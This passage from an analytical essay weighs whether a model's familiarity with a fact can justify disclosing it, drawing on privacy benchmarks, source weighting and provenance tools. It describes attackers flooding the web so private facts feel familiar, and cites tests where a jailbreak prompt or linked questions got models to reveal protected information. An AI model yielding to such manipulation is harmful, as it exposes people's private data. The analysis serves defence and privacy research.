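### Making a public fact seem obscure

Because the rule withholds unfamiliar facts, an attacker can also suppress a public fact by removing text about it. Waight and colleagues point out that states combine flooding with censorship, which removes critical text before any crawler can collect it. If a government deletes most reports of a protest, a model may be too unfamiliar with the protest to answer questions about it. The rule would then extend the censorship to users in other countries.

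People may be able to suppress a fact by publishing competing claims, even if nobody deletes anything. Suppose a user asks what crime a minister committed, and the model gives "bribery" a probability of 0.90, above the threshold t of 0.60. The minister's supporters then publish many pages saying that it was only an accounting offence. If the probabilities become 0.50 for bribery and 0.45 for the accounting offence, the model withholds both, even though it still rates bribery as more likely. Someone whose phone number has leaked could protect it in the same way by publishing false numbers, although one of those might belong to somebody else.

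### Weighting sources by quality

A defender of the rule could reply that copies should not all count equally. If sᵢ is the source of the i-th copy of a fact x, and w(sᵢ) is a weight between 0 and 1 for that source's quality, the weighted exposure is

W(x) = Σᵢ w(sᵢ)

If each page from a propaganda network had a weight of 0.01, 400 of them would count as 4. An official register with a weight of 1 and five newspapers with weights of 0.8 each would together count as 5. This would make flooding much harder, but the model can't calculate the weighted count W(x) after ordinary training, because that training doesn't record where each page came from.

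The developer would have to apply the weights during training, for example by changing the loss on each token from −log p to −w(s) log p. Text from poor sources would then change the model less. The model would also learn less from small local sites and forums, which may be the only sources for many harmless obscure facts.

Labelling sources in the hope that the model learns to discount the bad ones seems less promising. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that the apparent credibility of documents had little effect on how well fine-tuning implanted a false fact. Direct statements of the fact and consistency among the documents mattered more, and an attacker controls both.

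Models can consider sources named in the prompt, but repetition easily overrides this. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims about invented people and things. The models generally favoured government sources over social media users, but all of them switched to a user's claim when the prompt repeated it, although the repetition added no new source. Telling the models to ignore repetition was usually not enough. In one small model, special training and a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources. This is encouraging for search results, but nobody has shown that it works for text a model saw during training.

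Assigning the weights would be difficult too. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state articles came from known government or news sites, so a list of such sites would have missed most of them. Planted comments can appear on reputable pages, so the developer would have to weight individual passages as well as websites. The developer would also have to recognize when fifty sites are repeating one source. In some languages, giving state media very little weight would effectively remove much of the available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media at 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

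Even accurate source weights would protect people better against lies than against leaks. A careful newspaper is less likely than a propaganda site to invent a theft, but it may accurately report the contents of a stolen medical record, and the private information would then appear in good sources. To handle such cases, the developer would need to record how each fact became public, and a model that could consult that record would have little need to rely on familiarity.

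## Turning familiarity into a disclosure decision

A developer who has no record of how each fact became public can still treat a model's familiarity with a fact as evidence that it is public. The developer then has to decide how strong that evidence is and how likely a fact must be to be public before the model shares it. The numbers in the example below are invented because no study seems to have measured how often public and private facts are familiar to a model.

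### From familiarity to a probability

Suppose that 70% of public facts and 20% of private facts feel familiar, and that 80% of the facts users request are public. Of 1,000 requests, 800 are for public facts, and 560 of those facts feel familiar. The other 200 are for private facts, and 40 of those feel familiar. The probability that a familiar fact is public is

P(public | familiar) = 560 / (560 + 40) ≈ 0.93

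The remaining 400 facts feel unfamiliar, and 240 of them are public. An unfamiliar fact is therefore still more likely to be public (a 60% chance) than private.

The result is very different for phone numbers and home addresses. Suppose only 10% of the ones users ask for are public. Of 1,000 requests, 70 are for public items that feel familiar and 180 are for private items that feel familiar. A familiar phone number or address then has only a 28% chance (70/250) of being public, even though the model's memory is as good as before.

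Familiarity multiplies the odds that a fact is public by the likelihood ratio, 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. This raises the odds from 4:1 to 14:1 for requests in general, but only from 1:9 to 3.5:9 for phone numbers and addresses. A developer who tested the rule on general questions and then applied it to phone numbers would badly overestimate its safety.

### Weighing a leak against a refusal

Let p be the probability that a fact is public, L the cost of a leak, and R the cost of a wrongful refusal. Sharing the fact has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and withholding it has an expected cost of pR. Sharing is better when

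(1 − p)L < pR, or p > L/(L + R)

If a leak is 20 times as bad as a refusal, then L = 20, R = 1, and the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. Even the familiar fact has only a 93% probability of being public, so the model should withhold it. The table compares four policies over the same 1,000 general requests. The last row assumes that the developer raises the familiarity threshold t until only 40% of public facts and 4% of private ones pass.

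| Policy | Public facts withheld | Private facts shared | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share everything | 0 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Share familiar facts | 240 | 40 | 1,040 |
| Withhold everything | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Share only very familiar facts | 480 | 8 | 640 |

With the original value of t, the familiarity rule does worse than a model that refuses every request. The stricter version does better than both because its likelihood ratio is 10, so a fact that passes has about a 98% probability of being public. But it withholds 60% of the public facts. For phone numbers and addresses, the ratio would have to be 180 for that probability to reach the 95% threshold.

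L and R also vary between facts, so a single value of t can't suit them all. If leaking a fact would do as much harm as refusing to share it, the threshold is 50%, and the model should share a fact that has a 60% chance of being public, even if the fact is unfamiliar. For the address of somebody hiding from a violent partner, L could be thousands of times R.

The model can also give a partial answer. *Say Something Else* (2026) treats privacy as a matter of how much information is enough for the purpose. If a user wants to post a book to a professor, the department's address is enough. Suppose this answer has a loss of 0.3 when the home address is public, because it is less convenient, and 1 when it is private. At p = 0.93, the partial answer has an expected loss of about 0.35, compared with 1.33 for giving the home address and 0.93 for refusing.

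### The effect of flooding

If attackers flood the web with every private fact they target, all of those facts will feel familiar to the model. For those facts, the likelihood ratio falls from 3.5 to 0.7/1 = 0.7. Because the ratio is below 1, familiarity is now evidence that a fact is private. With the same starting probability of 80%, a familiar fact has about a 74% chance of being public, but a developer who doesn't know about the flooding would still estimate 93%.

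Attackers will usually reach only some private facts. If they flood a share f of the private facts that users request, the ratio is

0.7 / (0.2 + 0.8f)

The ratio is 2.5 at f = 10% and falls to 1 at f = 62.5%, where familiarity is uninformative. Because f is a share of requests, a few flooded facts can make it large if many people ask about them, as they might after a scandal.

### Four uses of familiarity

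So far, the calculation has assumed that every public fact is safe to share. Suppose instead that 5% of public facts would be harmful to repeat to the person asking. Even if the model were certain that a fact was public, the probability that sharing it was safe would be only 95%, just below the threshold of 20/21, so no amount of evidence that the fact is public could justify disclosing it. OpenAI takes a similar view in its rule against giving out private information that is already online. According to its document *Privacy designed with intelligence*, the company fine-tunes its models to refuse requests for such information.

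The model therefore needs to estimate whether disclosure is appropriate, and familiarity could contribute to that decision in four ways.

Under the original rule, the model discloses any fact it finds familiar without a further check. This works best for a small offline model that answers questions about films, geography and similar subjects, where nearly every requested fact is public and a leak would do little harm. If 99% of the requested facts are public, a familiar one has a 99.7% chance of being public. The main objection is that the model would also disclose familiar items when most of them are private, as with the phone numbers above, and that an attacker can get an item disclosed by publishing copies of it.

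A developer could instead use familiarity as a veto, so that the model withholds every unfamiliar fact and passes familiar ones on to other checks. The case for a veto is strongest for contact details. In the example, an unfamiliar phone number has only a 4% chance of being public, and the model may have made it up. Flooding is also less useful to an attacker, because it removes only one obstacle. However, a veto on all requests would block 240 public facts to stop 160 private ones, and many of those public facts would be the obscure statistics and local records that users already struggle to get. It makes more sense to limit the veto to contact details and similarly sensitive information.

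Familiarity can also be combined with other evidence. If other evidence makes a fact 90% likely to be public, the odds are 9 to 1. Familiarity multiplies them by 3.5, giving 31.5 to 1, or about 97%, which is enough to settle a borderline case. But the inputs overlap, so multiplying their separate factors can overstate the odds. Suppose learning that somebody holds public office multiplies the odds by 6. Most facts about officials are familiar to models, perhaps 90% of the public ones and 60% of the private ones, so among officials familiarity multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The correct combined factor is then 9, not the 21 that results from using 3.5 for familiarity. To avoid this double counting, the developer would need many facts that people had already judged appropriate or inappropriate to share.

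Finally, the model can use familiarity only to judge how accurate its answer is likely to be. Other checks determine whether it may answer, and familiarity determines how confidently it words the answer. This suits an obscure public fact such as the fence law, which the model can state with a warning that it may be wrong. This use also best fits what familiarity measures, although the signal is imperfect even here. The main objection is that nothing else stops a leak when the other checks fail. A strong memory then makes the leak worse, because an address the model recalls well is more likely to lead a stalker to the right home.

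The table applies each use to facts from earlier examples, assuming that the other checks judge correctly.

| Use of familiarity | Mayor's office number (familiar) | State fence law (unfamiliar) | Patient's email address, leaked on 300 pages (familiar) | Mayor's personal number (unfamiliar) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | Share | Withhold | Share | Withhold |
| Veto on all requests | Share | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
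| One input | Share | Probably share | Probably withhold | Withhold |
| Guide to accuracy | Share | Share with a warning | Withhold | Withhold |

Using familiarity only to judge accuracy gives the best results here, but this depends largely on the assumption that the other checks work well. If they are poor, using familiarity to veto disclosure could be safer.

### Kind of information, public role and setting

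The easiest thing to check is what kind of information is being requested. A model can recognize a request for a home address or a diagnosis from its wording, without remembering anything about the person, and flooding does not change the category. The category affects both the starting probability and how much harm a leak would do. Nearly all requested facts about how legislators voted are public and harmless, so a model can share even unfamiliar ones, as long as they are accurate. Working passwords are at the other extreme, and a model should withhold even familiar ones. But categories are too crude to separate the mayor's two phone numbers.

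The subject's public role helps in such cases. Suppose that 60% of the phone numbers users request for elected officials are public, compared with 10% for people in general. A familiar number then has an 84% chance of being public instead of 28%, which is still below 95%. A public role also justifies sharing only facts related to it, such as a mayor's office number and voting record, but not her daughter's school. Roles also end, and a model trained two years ago may still treat a retired councillor as a current one.

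The setting of a request includes who is asking and why. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) varies whether the situation calls for the information and whether the person asking has a legitimate role in receiving it. In some of its scenarios, the person asking would be entitled to the information in another setting but not in this one. For example, a landlord may ask applicants about their income but isn't entitled to know a neighbour's.

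A chatbot usually can't verify a user's role, so a claim to be someone's doctor is weak evidence. A stated bad intention is much stronger evidence, because users have little reason to invent one. OpenAI applied this reasoning to dangerous requests in its October 2025 Model Spec, under which the model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb but should refuse if the user wants the figure in order to build one. The same reasoning would justify withholding an ordinary office address from a user who has just threatened the person working there.

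### Provenance learned in training

Provenance could separate the mayor's two numbers directly. Ordinary training doesn't store it, but a developer can change the training.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues gave each training document an identifier and taught a model with 1.1 billion parameters to cite those identifiers. They created 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people, and built each identifier from the first letters of those people's surnames. They trained the model on the documents, then trained it to answer questions about half of them with citations, and tested it on the other half.

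The position of the identifier strongly affected how well the model cited its sources. When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model seemed to associate it with the whole text and cited poorly when asked about a single fact. When it followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and ranked the right source first for 47.3% of those answers, but the repetition increased the training text by about 80%. Placing the identifier once at the end also worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before naming the source, though reciting a private document could itself leak information.

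The method did not transfer well to real text. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, with titles as identifiers. On questions about scientific papers, repeating the title after each fact gave a 7-billion-parameter model a citation precision (the share of its citations that named the expected paper) of 2.5%.

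Huang and colleagues then generated practice questions in both directions. Some gave the model a title and asked about the document's contents, and others asked it to name the sources behind an answer. This raised precision to 32.6%. The practice material was about seven times as long as the original text, and performance was still improving when the researchers tried even more. Repeating the documents was much less useful. In one test, repetition raised the model's accuracy from 27.0% to 74.6% when it had to name a source from the full document, but lowered it from 7.8% to 6.0% when it had to name the source of its own answers.

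About two-thirds of the best model's citations for scientific facts were therefore wrong by this measure, although some may have named another paper that also supported the answer. Citations this unreliable shouldn't decide whether a model releases an address, because it could attribute a leaked list to an official register. A model also can't learn much from a title about the terms on which somebody shared the document. Broad labels such as "court record" or "stolen data" might be easier to learn than thousands of titles and more useful for privacy, but neither study tested them.

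### Looking a fact up in the training text

A developer with access to the training text can count how often a fact appears in it instead of inferring this from the model's memory. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that does such counts in under 20 milliseconds on average across 1.4 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow.

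The same idea works with letters. The endings of "banana", sorted alphabetically, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The two that begin with "an" are next to each other, so a program can count occurrences of "an" by finding the first and last entries in that block, without reading the whole text. Infini-gram can also find documents that contain several strings, such as a person's name and a phone number. This measures how exposed the link between them is, which can't be judged from familiarity with the name alone.

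*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies the same technology to the answers of the open OLMo models. It looks for the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, keeps the most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. Users can see the web address of most documents from the main stage of training.

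If the model recalled the mayor's personal number, such a search could show that the only match was a forum post. A separate program could then block the answer before the user saw it. Counting matches would not be enough, since a leaked number may have been copied hundreds of times, but the web addresses and surrounding text would often show where the copies came from.

The main practical obstacle is that OLMoTrace works only when the provider has the model's full training data, and most commercial developers don't publish theirs. Outside researchers can search other large collections instead. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made 46 terabytes of internet text searchable with an index much smaller than a standard suffix array. But if a number is missing from one collection, a commercial model may still have been trained on it.

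Exact matching also misses changed wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, in tests on code with renamed variables, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top for passages longer than 15 tokens. Short strings such as phone numbers are easier to match if the software allows for different spacing and punctuation. OLMoTrace's creators also warn that a matching document may not have caused the model's answer, and that the tool could make personal information in the training data easier to find. A developer may therefore want to use such an index only internally.

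Live search can similarly show whether a page still exists and who published it, but it can also lead straight to a data broker. In Huang and colleagues' tests, citations from memory were better than retrieved ones when retrieval was poor, and worse when it was good. Combining the two generally worked best.

### Tests of models' privacy judgments

These inputs help only if the model, or software around it, weighs them sensibly. An early test, PrivQA, used a simpler task than open-ended judgment. Chen, Mendes and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Instructed to Protect Personal Information?*, told models to withhold information about a named group, such as Italian citizens, or a kind of information, such as locations, and to answer everything else. The questions concerned public figures, so the researchers did not expose anybody's secrets. They combined the share of protected questions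 that a model refused (sensitivity) with the share of other questions that it answered (specificity):

protection score = 2 / (1/sensitivity + 1/specificity)

A model that refused 20% of the protected questions and answered 90% of the others would score about 33%, because the formula penalizes poor performance on either task. With a plain instruction, GPT-3.5 scored 32.8% on groups and 55.2% on kinds of information. It did much better when it drafted an answer, checked the draft against the instruction, and then responded to the question "Are you sure?"

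Even with these extra steps, the models protected obscure people less than famous ones. GPT-3.5 refused 80% of protected questions about the most-viewed people on Wikipedia, but only 20% of those about the least-viewed. For GPT-4, the figures were 100% and 60%. The researchers attribute this gap to how rarely obscure people appear in training text. A model can't apply a rule about Italians to someone it can't identify as Italian. This is some of the best evidence for using familiarity as a veto, since a model that declined to discuss unfamiliar people would have protected the ones this instruction missed.

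Users could also get around the instructions. With a well-known jailbreak prompt, the share of protected questions about people's professions that GPT-4 answered rose from 0% to 22.6%. GPT-3.5 always disclosed some kinds of protected information, including locations, when the researchers asked for it through two linked questions. These models are long obsolete, but later models also have problems with privacy judgments.

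Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, looked for the parts of contextual integrity inside four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They could identify the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing from the models' activations with near-perfect accuracy, and each had its own set of directions. A classifier trained on examples the researchers invented also distinguished appropriate from inappropriate sharing in a separate test set, with an AUC of up to 0.84.

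The models often failed to act on this information. Llama 3.1 8B leaked private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios, half of which called for sharing and half for secrecy. If all the leaks came from the secrecy scenarios, it leaked in 85 of those 100. Pushing its activations along all three sets of directions together cut the leak rate to 5%, but pushing along only one increased it. This failure resembles the gap between recognizing a name and acting on that recognition. The results suggest that developers could base disclosure on internal signals that are more relevant than familiarity.

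These scenarios differ from the familiarity problem, however, because the prompt told the model who had shared the secret and with whom. When a model recalls a phone number from training, it usually doesn't have that information, so a model that passed these tests could still misjudge whether to disclose the number.

Larger models make similar mistakes. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark, PrivacyLens, in which leading models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions. Those models also often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a direct question about privacy. For example, a model may correctly identify a colleague's illness as confidential when asked, then mention it in an email it writes for the user.

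The tests depend on debatable judgments. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes using GPT-5.5 to try to recreate the labels for another benchmark, CIMemories. GPT-5.5 labeled an applicant's therapy attendance and anxiety scores as necessary for explaining uneven grades to an admissions committee. Many applicants would disagree, and a model graded against such labels would lose points for withholding this information.

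People also disagree about how private a text is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025), 677 people and 13 models rated texts such as emails, reviews and mental health posts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). Agreement was 0.39 among the people and 0.58 among the models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The models agreed strongly with the average human rating but much less with individuals. They were slightly more cautious than people, with an average rating of 2.6 compared with 2.4.

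Matching the average is useful for setting a default value of L, but the harm a leak would do to a particular person can be very different from the average. One participant rated any text as harmless if it didn't identify its author, while others went by the topic or the likely embarrassment. Participants also judged how private a text was, not whether a chatbot should repeat it to a particular user.

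*Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes that an accountable authority, such as a hospital's privacy office, rather than the model, decide in advance how each document may be used. The authority would record its decision in a label, which software would enforce mechanically. This suits a system that retrieves documents, because the label can stay attached to the file. Facts that a model recalls from its weights no longer have a label, so an authority could set rules only for whole categories, such as private individuals' home addresses.
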